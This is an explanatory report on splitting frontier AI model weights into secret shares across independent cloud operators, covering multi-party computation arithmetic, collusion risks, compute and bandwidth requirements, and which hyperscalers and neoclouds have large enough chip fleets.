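# Finding independent operators to host secret-shared frontier model weights

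## Why split model weights need independent hosts

Secret-shared hosting lets the owner of an AI model run it on other companies' computers without letting any one of those companies obtain the model. The owner splits the model into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives each share to a different company, its host. The hosts answer users' requests together, each computing on its own share. Cryptographers call the splitting secret sharing and the joint computing secure multi-party computation (MPC). A host acting alone learns nothing about the model, but hosts that combine their shares can rebuild it. The owner therefore has to find hosts that will not combine their shares, and preferably hosts that could not.

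### What a host could copy

The weights to be protected are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its answers. To answer a request, a computer converts the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to produce the next word or piece of a word (a token). This process is inference. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, or parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). RAND's 2024 study of how to protect frontier models (the most capable of their time) from theft put the size of the weights in the terabytes. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief avoids by copying the weights. The thief then needs only chips for inference, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand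 tokens, and the architecture (the layout of the network), which the structure of the weights may reveal.

Owners still send weights to other companies, mostly because they lack machines. Inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and operators wire thousands of them into clusters. The biggest operators, called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, the largest companies have the money and credit to build for themselves, while younger developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rely on others, and Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts with suppliers that range from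 former cryptocurrency miners to Amazon. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, covers one of these contracts, a reported six-year deal for 460 megawatts of capacity from Nscale. Owners also use other companies' clouds to reach more customers. OpenAI now sells its models through Google Cloud as well as through Microsoft and Amazon, as The News International's *OpenAI partners with Google Cloud to sell flagship AI models to enterprises* describes, because corporate customers like to buy where they already have an account.

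Cohere's *Security Model* describes the infrastructure provider as a highly privileged party that, in an ordinary deployment, can read anything in the host's memory. Confidential computing reduces this access by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a sealed part of the hardware, and releasing the key only to software whose identity has been verified. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against an administrator who reads memory or an attacker who copies weights from a disk, but excludes physical attacks and side channels (information leaked through timing, for example). A host has physical possession of the hardware, so it could attempt a physical attack. Beyond confidential computing, *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that many commercial deployments fall back on private clouds or legal agreements.

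People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order a team to extract the weights of Anthropic's Claude models from the provider's own data centres, and that the team would succeed without much difficulty. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applies the same security standard in cloud environments as everywhere else. In a second reply, Anthropic said its policy did not cover theft by a provider's executives and doubted that teams with such a job exist. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of a theft. Habryka guessed there was about a 6 percent chance that one of the three providers would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. His claim that they could take the weights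 is harder to dismiss, because they control the machines. Secret sharing removes that ability, since one share is useless to a host that cannot get the others.

### Splitting one weight

An owner can split a weight of 7 between two hosts using arithmetic modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of a sum. The owner draws a random digit, say 9, and sends it to host A. Host B gets 8, because 9 + 8 = 17, which ends in 7. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) gives the general rule as [x]₁ + [x]₂ ≡ x (mod Q), where Q is the modulus and the bracketed terms are the two shares.

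Host B cannot rule out any value for the weight by looking at its 8. If A holds a 9 the weight is 7, if A holds a 0 the weight is 8, and all ten possibilities for A's digit are equally likely. No amount of computing power can narrow them down. Real systems round each weight to a whole number on a fine scale, use a far larger modulus such as 2^64, and draw a fresh random number for every weight. Each host must then store a share at least as large as the original model.

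The hosts can add two shared numbers without sending each other anything. Suppose they also hold shares of a second number, 5, as 2 and 3. Host A adds its own two digits and keeps the last digit of the sum (9 + 2 = 11, so 1), and host B does the same (8 + 3 = 11, so 1). They now hold shares of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5.

Multiplication is harder because it combines shares held by different parties. The product (9 + 8) × (2 + 3) contains the terms 9 × 3 and 8 × 2, and in each term A holds one factor and B holds the other. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers a and b and their product c, all of which someone generates and splits into shares beforehand. Here is one, next to the weight and a user's input.

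| | Value | Host A's share | Host B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight x | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Input y | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Random a | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Random b | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| c = a × b | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Each host subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and sends both results to the other. Host A sends 8 and 3, and host B sends 5 and 6. By adding the results and keeping only the last digit, both learn that x − a is 3 and y − b is 9. Neither knows a, so they learn nothing about the weight from the 3. The product they want is (a + 3) × (b + 9), or c + 9a + 3b + 27, and they hold shares of a, b and c. Host A computes the whole expression with its shares and gets 9. Host B leaves out the 27, which should be counted only once, and gets 6. These add up to 15, which ends in 5, as does 7 × 5 = 35.

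The hosts can use a triple only once. If the same *a* masked two weights, subtracting one published difference from the other would reveal the difference between the weights. Nonlinear steps, which a neural network has in every layer, also need messages and prepared material. Huang and colleagues therefore separate an offline phase, in which somebody makes the triples and keys, from the online phase that answers a request. All of this is slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, a three-party system, takes about five minutes per token on a model of only 7 billion parameters.

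### Who must stay apart

The idea of hiding a model from cloud providers by splitting its weights predates today's large models. In *POLYDNN*, which builds on their 2019 work with Gudes, Derbeko and Dolev (2021) proposed spreading a network's weights over several providers so that none could copy and reuse the model. If the owner approximates the whole network by one polynomial and shares out the coefficients, the hosts can compute without exchanging messages, which makes it harder for them to collude. Derbeko and Dolev tested the approximation on a small classifier of clothing pictures with two hidden layers. It seems unlikely to work for a frontier model, because the degree of the polynomial multiplies with every layer (30 for one layer in their tests, so 900 for two) and large models have dozens. Hosts of a frontier model will have to communicate, so they will know one another.

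The smallest arrangement has two hosts with one additive share each, as in the example above. In *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020), the owner shares the model and the user shares the query between two independent servers, and both stay private as long as the servers do not collude. *QUOTIENT* (2019) also has the two servers train the model on shared data, so that each finishes with one share of the weights. The weights leak only if A and B combine their shares. The hosts can make their own triples with heavier cryptography, which takes longer. The *QUOTIENT* guarantee holds for semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. It does not cover a server that sends false messages.

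A dealer relieves the two hosts of that preparation by making the triples and sending out their shares. It never needs to handle a weight, but it can recover the weights by colluding with either host. If the dealer knows that a is 4 and the host knows that x − a is 3, they can add the two to get the weight, 7. A dealer could also do this without a host's help by tapping an unencrypted link between the hosts. The owner therefore needs A, B and the dealer to be independent of one another. *SecGNN* (2022), a design for running graph neural networks in the cloud, similarly uses two servers that hold the shares and do most of the work, and a third that assists them. It gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft as examples of operators for the three. The model owner could avoid using a third company by acting as the dealer, since it already knows the weights, but it would then have to produce fresh random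 material as fast as the hosts use it up.

Three hosts can also do without a dealer by holding replicated shares. The owner splits a weight of 7 into three parts, such as 4, 6 and 7, which add up to 17, a number ending in 7. Host A gets 4 and 6, B gets 6 and 7, and C gets 7 and 4. Each host lacks one part, so it still faces ten equally likely weights. Multiplication needs less communication, because at least one host holds both parts of every pair that must be multiplied. Each host computes its portion alone, then passes one masked result to a neighbour so that every host again holds two parts. However, any two hosts together hold all three parts, so three hosts protect the owner against collusion no better than two do, and arguably worse, because there are three pairs that could collude instead of one.

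Adding hosts improves security only if the number of shares needed to reconstruct the weights also rises. Derbeko and Dolev point to protocols that stay secure when a minority of semi-honest parties collude. That minority is at most one of three hosts or two of five, so with five hosts, three would have to collude.

Some information leaks whichever hosts are chosen. The hosts normally see the architecture because they have to run it, although Derbeko and Dolev suggest adding dummy units with zeroed connections to obscure it. They also warn that anyone who collects enough answered queries can learn the network.

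### What independence means

In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) observed that many academic papers assume non-colluding servers, and asked how a single organisation could set them up. They first consider renting virtual machines from several cloud providers and putting one share on each. No provider sees more than its own share, but the developer's administrator account has access to all the machines, so a thief who steals those credentials gets every share. They conclude that absolute separation is very hard to achieve, and that a good approximation is to cede control to different organisations that run servers on different clouds, with different hardware and perhaps in different places.

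For a model owner's purposes, hosts are independent when no person or company can use control, access or leverage to obtain enough shares to rebuild the weights. Control means the power to give hosts orders, as a common parent company has. Access means being able to read shares without owning the host. A landlord whose building houses both hosts' clusters may have it, and so may a contractor who administers both. Leverage means being able to make a host hand over its share, as a large lender or a chip supplier the host cannot replace might. Because the test is what someone could do, two hosts with the same owner fail it even if both are honest.

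*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning* (2018) already urged attention to where the servers are and which entities control them. That covers the control part of this definition and much of the access part, but not the lender. Huang and colleagues consider non-collusion difficult to guarantee when all the servers are in one place, let alone under one provider, so they treat long-distance links between hosts as the normal case, even though distance slows every exchange of messages.

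A host's relationship with the model owner is separate from its independence from the other hosts. The first affects whether the host would try to collude, and the second affects whether it could succeed. Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and develops competing models, and Amazon is also both an investor and a supplier. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged in its share-offering documents that such overlapping roles can create incentives not fully aligned with its own. A competitor has more reason than most to want the weights, but it learns nothing from one share if it cannot get the other. Splitting the weights between two hosts gives no protection if one controls the other, even if both are on excellent terms with the owner.

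A model owner could keep one of two shares on its own machines and need only one outside host. No outsider could then rebuild the weights without breaking into the owner's systems. Dauterman and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which Firefox collects usage statistics with two servers, running one itself while the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group runs the other. But a model owner that did this would have to do about half of the computing itself, and most owners rent capacity because they do not have enough. An owner without enough capacity must find two outside companies, or three if it wants replicated shares or an outside dealer. Each company that holds shares needs a fleet large enough to run a frontier model with the extra computing that secret sharing requires.

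## What each host must be able to run

A host needs enough memory to hold its share, enough chips to compute on it, and a connection to the other hosts fast enough to keep those chips from sitting idle. The amounts depend on the size of the model, which the developers of the leading closed models rarely publish. Mistral (2026) reports that its Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Anyone can download this model, so its weights don't need to be hidden, but its size is typical of models whose owners would want to hide theirs.

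### Memory

Operators commonly store each weight in 8 bits, or one byte, so the unprotected model takes up 1.05 terabytes. Shares take up more space because their modulus has to exceed every number that comes up in the calculation. With a smaller modulus, the hosts can get the wrong result. If they multiply 7 by 5 modulo 10, for example, they end up with shares of 5 instead of 35.

MPC works on integers (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024, *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*), so a system might multiply every value by 4,096 and round, which turns 0.5 into 2,048. The product of two such values is on a scale of 4,096 × 4,096, or nearly 17 million, and each layer adds up thousands of products. A modulus of 2^64 leaves room for these large sums. A share can take any value below the modulus, so it needs all 64 bits, or eight bytes, even if the weight itself needed only one byte. A host with replicated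 shares holds two parts of every weight, so it needs sixteen bytes per weight.

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, an online hardware calculator page for Mistral's previous large model, counts about 127 GB of that as usable. The following numbers for Mistral Large 4 use that figure.

| What the host stores | Bytes per weight | Total | H200 chips | Eight-chip servers |
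|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected weights | 1 | 1.05 TB | 9 | 2 |
| One additive share | 8 | 8.4 TB | 67 | 9 |
| Replicated shares | 16 | 16.8 TB | 133 | 17 |

Nine servers is a small order for a company that rents out AI chips. According to LLM Stats' *Mistral Large 3 (675B Instruct 2512)*, Mistral trained that model on 3,000 H200s, about 45 times as many as it would take to hold an additive share of its successor. Storage requirements alone therefore exclude few operators. A share that nobody is computing on needs no AI chips, since its 8.4 TB fits on one or two disks.

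Hosts also need memory for the key-value cache, the intermediate results they store for every earlier token while answering a request. ApX puts this cache at 352 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 3 at 16 bits per number, which would be 1.4 megabytes as 64-bit shares. Mistral Large 4 accepts requests of up to a million tokens. If its cache takes the same space per token, one request of that length would occupy 1.4 TB on each host, or 12 more H200s.

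### Integer arithmetic on graphics chips

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for the chip time that one token costs in ordinary inference:

GPU-seconds per token = max( p × N / (b × B), 2 × N / C )

N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, b the number of requests in a batch, B the speed at which the chip reads its memory, and C the number of operations it performs per second. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, so each request's share of the reading time is p × N / (b × B). The arithmetic for each request takes 2 × N / C, because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. The chip can read and compute at the same time, so the slower of the two limits its speed. With 52 billion active weights and 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak of an Nvidia H100 at 16 bits, the arithmetic takes a tenth of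 a millisecond.

Shares raise p from one byte to eight, so the reading takes eight times as long. The arithmetic slows down even more, because AI chips get their speed from matrix units that multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and cannot multiply 64-bit integers. A host can split each 64-bit number into eight 8-bit pieces and multiply the pieces, which makes 64 pairs, but 28 of these affect only digits that the modulus 2^64 discards. The host therefore needs 36 small multiplications for each one in the unprotected model, and must then align and add the results. It could instead use the chip's general-purpose integer units, which need only three 32-bit multiplications for the same product but are far slower than the matrix units.

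A host with replicated shares does two integer multiplications per weight, one for each part it holds. An outside dealer does about as many integer multiplications as a host, because to prepare a triple for a layer it must multiply a random matrix as large as that layer's weights by fresh random numbers for every token.

Neural networks also contain steps that are not multiplications, such as finding the largest of several numbers, taking an exponential or dividing. These steps take almost no time on ordinary chips but are slow on shares, because neither host can tell from its own share whether one number is larger than another. The two hosts have to work it out together in many small exchanges. Rathee and colleagues found that such steps took more than 88 percent of the running time on inputs of 2,048 tokens in the fastest arrangements, which use three hosts or two hosts and a dealer. When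 the model writes its answer one token at a time, multiplications take most of the time. They also reported that SIGMA, the most efficient system they knew of in 2024, took 73 times as long overall as ordinary inference.

### Hiding which experts run

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts. Most of its weights sit in separate blocks, called experts, and in each layer a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion weights at a time. Hosts that compute on shares cannot easily take advantage of this, because the router's choice is also secret-shared.

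*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma. If the protocol reveals which experts the model chooses for a token, the machines can skip the others, but the choice reveals something about the user's text. If the machines run every expert and discard the unwanted results while they are still secret-shared, nothing leaks, but the saving is lost. For Mistral Large 4, running every expert takes 1.05 trillion weight multiplications per token instead of 52 billion, about 20 times as many. The total work would grow by somewhat less, because some of it, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, does not depend on the number of experts.

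An owner who wants to protect only the weights may be willing to reveal which experts the model uses. *CipherGenome* (2026), a design for running a mixture-of-experts model on genetic sequences, lets servers see the layer and expert for every job and treats both as public in its threat model. The weights in that design are also public, however, so it is little evidence of what the choices would reveal about hidden weights. The choices depend on the router's weights, so a host that recorded enough choices, especially for queries it had sent itself, could probably learn something about the router. The router is a tiny part of the model, and a thief would still lack the experts, which hold most of the weights.

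Shen and colleagues propose a more efficient way to hide which expert is chosen. The user's machine and the server hold shares of a list that has a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other. The server multiplies each expert's weights by the matching entry and adds up the results under homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is an encrypted copy of the chosen expert's weights, so the server runs only that expert. With this method, a model could grow 63-fold while its running time grew 15-fold.

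This scheme hides the user's text and the choice of expert from the server, but the server knows all the weights. If two hosts held the weights as shares, each selection alone would take one multiplication per weight across all the experts, as many as running all the experts on one token. The hosts would still avoid the slow nonlinear steps of the unused experts, but probably not the multiplications. *SecureRouter* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole models. Its servers make a secret-shared choice from a pool of models and fetch the parameters by oblivious transfer, in which the sender does not learn which item the receiver took.

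Selecting data without revealing which items were chosen is slow and uses a lot of bandwidth, even when the data is small. *MPCACHE* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines how to pick the few earlier tokens that matter for the next one while keeping the choice secret. The parties have to turn each secret position into a list of zeros with a single one, then multiply that list by the whole cache. In one example, this took 4.8 seconds and 416 megabytes of traffic. Grouping neighbouring tokens into clusters cut that to 0.065 seconds and about 1 megabyte. Nobody appears to have shown a similar gain for selecting among experts whose weights are themselves secret.

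### Messages between hosts

Huang and colleagues estimated how the connection between two hosts affects speed. They ran both hosts' software on one machine with separate resources, counted the messages and their sizes, and calculated how long these would take on five networks. Two were local, with a round trip of 0.02 milliseconds, and three were long-distance, with a round trip of 70 milliseconds. Their largest language model was BERT-Base, which classifies text and has 110 million weights in 12 layers. They compared two ways of handling the nonlinear steps, using inputs of 128 tokens.

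One way to compare secret-shared numbers is to convert the shares to binary and work through each comparison bit by bit. The other is function secret sharing. The hosts first reveal the number with a random mask added, which hides its value. Each host then applies a key, prepared beforehand, to the masked number and gets a share of the answer without further messages. Each key works only once, so the offline phase has to produce and deliver keys in bulk. The table gives seconds per input, with inputs processed one at a time.

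| Network | Bandwidth | Binary conversion, total | Function secret sharing, online only | Function secret sharing, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 GB/s | 9.1 | 2.3 | 24 |
| Local | 50 GB/s | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Long-distance | 70 MB/s | 243 | 47 | 301 |
| Long-distance | 1 GB/s | 187 | 34 | 55 |
| Long-distance | 50 GB/s | 183 | 33 | 38 |

Over a long distance, fifty times the bandwidth shortens binary conversion only from 187 seconds to 183, because the hosts spend that time waiting for replies. The difference in running time between the fast local and fast long-distance networks implies about 2,500 round trips for binary conversion and about 450 for function secret sharing. Only a shorter distance or a protocol with fewer rounds can reduce this wait, so some of it remains even with the fastest chips.

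Hosts can spread the network wait over many requests by processing them in batches. When Huang and colleagues batched 128 inputs on the fast long-distance network, throughput rose 51-fold for binary conversion. For function secret sharing it rose 25-fold online, but only 6.4-fold with the offline phase included, because batching does not reduce the number of keys. Batched binary conversion over the long distance reached more than half of its local throughput (0.28 inputs per second against 0.45). This benefits the operator, but at 0.28 inputs per second every user in a batch of 128 waits more than seven minutes. A chatbot would incur that wait for each new token, because each one needs a pass through the model.

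Storing and supplying the keys is a separate problem. In one simulation, an image classifier with only 270,000 weights needed 3.8 TB of keys to process 200 batches of 128 pictures. When the hosts' stock of keys was too small, jobs queued for more than 300 seconds while the hosts waited for the dealer. Huang and colleagues also found that data transfer accounts for most of the cost of both methods at Amazon's prices.

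*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports the fastest times for function secret sharing on large language models among the results here. Earlier systems used a separate hand-built protocol for each kind of nonlinear step. FuseFSS uses one compiler for the steps that act on a single number at a time, such as an exponential. The compiler turns each of them into a packed set of comparisons and a table lookup, followed by a little arithmetic on the shares. Steps that compare many numbers, such as finding the largest, still need their own standard protocols. Ma and colleagues tested the system with two parties, each with one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chip, and kept everything else the same as in SIGMA. BERT-Base took 1.15 seconds, compared with 1.61 for SIGMA, and the keys shrank from 18 GB to 14 GB. The models' accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of ordinary inference.

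The largest model Ma and colleagues ran was LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. An input of 64 tokens took 10.6 seconds and 160 GB of offline material. About 57 GB of this does not depend on the length of the input, and the rest grows by 1.6 GB per token. The fixed part is roughly seven bytes per weight, about what one would expect if it were random masks for the weights. Ma and colleagues describe the weights as public unless stated otherwise, but this suggests that these runs did mask them. If so, the hosts could reuse the fixed part, because the weights do not change between requests.

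At the two cents per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues took from Amazon's price list, transferring 1.6 GB per token costs 3.2 cents, so a million tokens would cost $32,000 in data transfer alone. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for a model with six times as many active weights. An owner could negotiate far better rates or put the dealer's machines next to the hosts', but no plausible discount would close a gap this large.

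Longer inputs increase both running time and network traffic. When Ma and colleagues lengthened the input for BERT-Base from 128 to 512 tokens, the time rose 4.6-fold and the traffic 7-fold. Zeng and colleagues trace this to attention, the step that relates each token to the others. Attention dominated both time and traffic when they generated text with the small model GPT-2, with either two or three parties. Commercial requests often run to thousands of tokens, so published figures for short inputs understate the time and traffic these requests would need.

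### The largest model so far

Speed has improved considerably. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a version of which was already circulating in 2023, used faster approximations of the nonlinear steps to reach five minutes per token on LLaMA-7B. Ma and colleagues process 64 tokens with the same model in 8.9 seconds. The two results come from different protocols and machines, so their ratio does not measure progress in either.

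*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) compares 62 systems published between 2022 and July 2026, checking every pair for differences in workload, threat model, accuracy and accounting. Of the 1,891 pairs, only one was directly comparable, and it was a deliberate reimplementation. Most of the systems ran models about the size of BERT, with two semi-honest parties. Protecting against hosts that send false messages would add substantial overhead.

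The largest model that anyone in the collection had run under standard cryptographic protection was SIGMA's, with 13 billion weights. Das and colleagues describe progress in size as having plateaued there. Mistral Large 4 has 81 times as many weights, or four times as many if only its 52 billion active weights count, which requires letting the hosts see which experts run. A 64-bit share of a 13-billion-weight model takes up 104 GB and fits on one H200, whereas a host of a trillion-weight model has to spread the protocol over at least nine servers and keep them synchronized with another company's servers.

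Das and colleagues also fitted a curve to each system's own results to project what a model with 70 billion weights would require. They estimated minutes to hours of computing per token, gigabytes of traffic at runtime and terabytes for a one-time setup. These figures are extrapolations, as are most of those below.

### Three levels of capacity

Each host needs 67 H200s to keep its share in the chips' memory ready for use, or 133 with replicated shares. These counts follow from the size of the model and assume only a 64-bit modulus and 127 GB of usable memory per chip.

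A slow service for a few users needs perhaps 150 chips per host if two hosts use function secret sharing with a dealer and run every expert. At each host, the share of the weights fills 67 chips, masks for the weights fill about as many again, and the rest hold intermediate results. LLaMA-3.1-8B took Ma and colleagues 10.6 seconds for 64 tokens on one chip per host. Mistral Large 4 has 131 times as many weights, so 150 chips per host would need about nine seconds for 64 tokens if the time grows in proportion and the work divides perfectly.

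The network would take far longer. BERT-Base needs about 450 round trips for its 12 layers, so a model with an assumed 60 layers would need about 2,250. At 70 milliseconds each, these would take more than two and a half minutes for every new token. The dealer's material would come to about 210 GB per token, which takes three and a half minutes to deliver over a connection of 1 GB per second. Users would get a token every few minutes, and an answer of 100 tokens would take most of a working day. That could suit an owner who wants to test the arrangement or run large batches overnight, but not a chatbot.

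Suppose the owner of a commercial service could serve its customers with 100 H100-equivalents if it did not hide the weights. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, and an H200 counts as about one. By Erdil's formula, these chips working at 15 percent of their peak would produce about 144,000 tokens per second, or 12 billion a day. At Mistral's price for output tokens, this would bring in about $26,000 a day, which is modest for a frontier developer.

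There are two ways to estimate how many chips each host would then need, assuming the hosts may see which experts run. The first is to multiply the number needed for ordinary inference by SIGMA's slowdown of 73, which gives 7,300. This is probably too low, since the slowdown comes from much smaller models and the ordinary inference it was compared with was probably less efficient than a busy commercial service. The second is to scale up from LLaMA-3.1-8B, which took 0.092 seconds for each additional token. That becomes 0.6 seconds for 52 billion active weights, so 144,000 tokens per second would occupy about 86,000 chips. This may be too high, since GPT-Neo has roughly ten times as many weights as GPT-2 but took less than five times as long in Ma and colleagues' tests. If the hosts have to run all the experts, both estimates rise 20-fold, to 147,000 and 1.7 million chips.

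| Level | Chips per host | What it delivers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a share | 67 (133 replicated) | No computing | 64-bit modulus, shares in chip memory |
| Slow, low-volume service | About 150 | A token every few minutes | All experts run, 70 ms between hosts, work divides perfectly |
| Commercial service, experts visible | 7,300 to 86,000 | 144,000 tokens per second | 100 chips would suffice without protection |
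| Commercial service, experts hidden | 147,000 to 1.7 million | 144,000 tokens per second | As above, with 20 times the work |

At the commercial level, hosts would be limited by bandwidth as well as by chips. Even with the experts visible, the dealer's material would be about 10 GB per token, if it too grows in proportion to the active weights. At 144,000 tokens per second, this is 1.5 million GB per second, about 30,000 times the capacity of the fastest connection that Huang and colleagues considered. The chip counts for a commercial service therefore assume a protocol that needs thousands of times less prepared material than today's.

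Each host needs this many chips because each runs the whole computation on its own share, and an outside dealer needs chips as well. The counts grow in proportion to volume, but even at a hundredth of the volume, each host would still need about 150 chips to hold its share and masks.

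## Which operators have large enough fleets

No public register lists the owners of the world's AI chips, so a model owner looking for hosts has to start from estimates. The most complete estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71 percent of the AI computing power it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The other 29 percent belongs to dozens of companies, so it may offer a model owner more choice than its size suggests.

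### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each kind manufacturers have sold, mainly from their reported revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among owners, assigning all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon because those companies design them for themselves. Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI chips, does not name its customers, but it tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud providers. That share was about half for most of 2025, not counting Meta. Epoch AI splits this revenue using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. Its estimated shares for 2025 are about 21 percent for Microsoft, 13 percent for Meta, 9 percent each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent for Oracle.

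Large buyers also get a discount, so they get more chips per dollar than other customers. If hyperscalers account for half of Nvidia's sales and pay 10 percent less than everyone else, the average price is 95 percent of the full price. Each dollar a hyperscaler spends then buys 95/90, or about 1.06, times as many chips as it would at the average price. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6 percent. It then runs the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs within plausible ranges, and publishes the median.

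Analysts cover Oracle less than any other hyperscaler, but its largest site, in Abilene, Texas, provides a rough check on its estimated share. A share of 7 to 8 percent implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about 250,000 by September, so about half of the purchases would have gone there. Epoch AI finds this plausible, but the check is too rough to rule out an error of a third.

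Epoch AI assigns chips to whichever company appears to control them, without applying legal criteria. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, they count as Microsoft's. A site that a company owns jointly with outside investors, such as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, counts as that company's alone. This method suits a search for hosts fairly well, because the operator has physical access to the machines, but it leaves out investors and lenders who may influence the operator.

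Chips also enter the count when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Of these, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two.

Epoch AI's ownership series still ends with the fourth quarter of 2025 because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not final. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025, so the fleets of late 2026 are probably much larger than these figures show.

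### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100-equivalents compare chips by their rated number of 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rating as 1,979 trillion, so a chip rated at twice that counts as two H100-equivalents. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3.

The H100-equivalent rating doesn't account for memory. An H100 and an H200 each count as one H100-equivalent, but the H100 has only 80 GB, so the additive share that fits on 67 H200s would take about 117 H100s.

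The rating also doesn't measure how fast a fleet would compute on shares. Secret sharing needs exact whole-number arithmetic, but the 8-bit operations in the rating may be floating-point operations, which round their results. Two fleets with the same rating could therefore differ greatly in speed on this work. Epoch AI warns that chips differ in memory, bandwidth and software, and that its conversions are most accurate for training. The fastest secret-sharing results described above came from Nvidia hardware, so an operator whose fleet consists mostly of TPUs or Trainium chips might have to reserve its Nvidia chips for this work or write new software.

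Epoch AI also does not record where each owner's chips are. This matters because two operators with huge fleets are a poor pair if their nearest sites with free chips are on different continents.

### The five hyperscalers

Google has the largest fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), and the remaining million or so are mostly Nvidia chips. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the others: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

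These add up to about 14.25 million out of 20 million, which matches the 71 percent. In a newsletter about the same data, Epoch AI put the share at about two-thirds, up from 60 percent. Either way, the five have most of the chips, and their share has grown much less than the total since early 2024.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all rent out AI chips, but they also use many themselves. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. That half includes business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models, so less is available to run other organizations' software. According to Epoch AI, it is unclear how the large companies divide their chips between cloud customers, their own AI laboratories, and products such as search and advertising.

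Meta has one of the largest fleets and has long had no cloud business. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power* reported that Meta was setting up a business to sell its excess capacity. The options were to charge developers to use AI models that Meta runs on its own machines, or to sell "raw" capacity, as CoreWeave does. A model owner would need raw capacity to run its own protocol. About a week later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed that the company was exploring the idea (Dina 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

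Meta's plan to rent out chips has not yet made it a candidate. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief expects its AI businesses, of which chip rental would be only one, to start adding revenue in 2027. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) took the plan as a sign that Meta does not have enough use for its own models. If so, Meta could have many chips to rent out, but it has also signed large contracts to rent chips from other operators, so it is hard to tell how many would be left over.

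### Neoclouds

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is the only one whose fleet Epoch AI estimates separately. The company reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. That is 1,472 watts for each added GPU, including the equipment around the chip. In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divided the additional 490 megawatts among chip types roughly in proportion to Nvidia's sales, and allowed more than 2,000 watts for each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. This gave a total of 497,000 GPUs, or about 781,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying the 850 megawatts by 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the ratio at the Abilene site, gives 734,000 instead.

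On 30 September 2026, CoreWeave (2026) had more than 1.7 gigawatts running. At the Abilene ratio, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and perhaps more, because newer chips do more work per watt. The company advertises 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power, but nearly two-thirds of this is not yet running.

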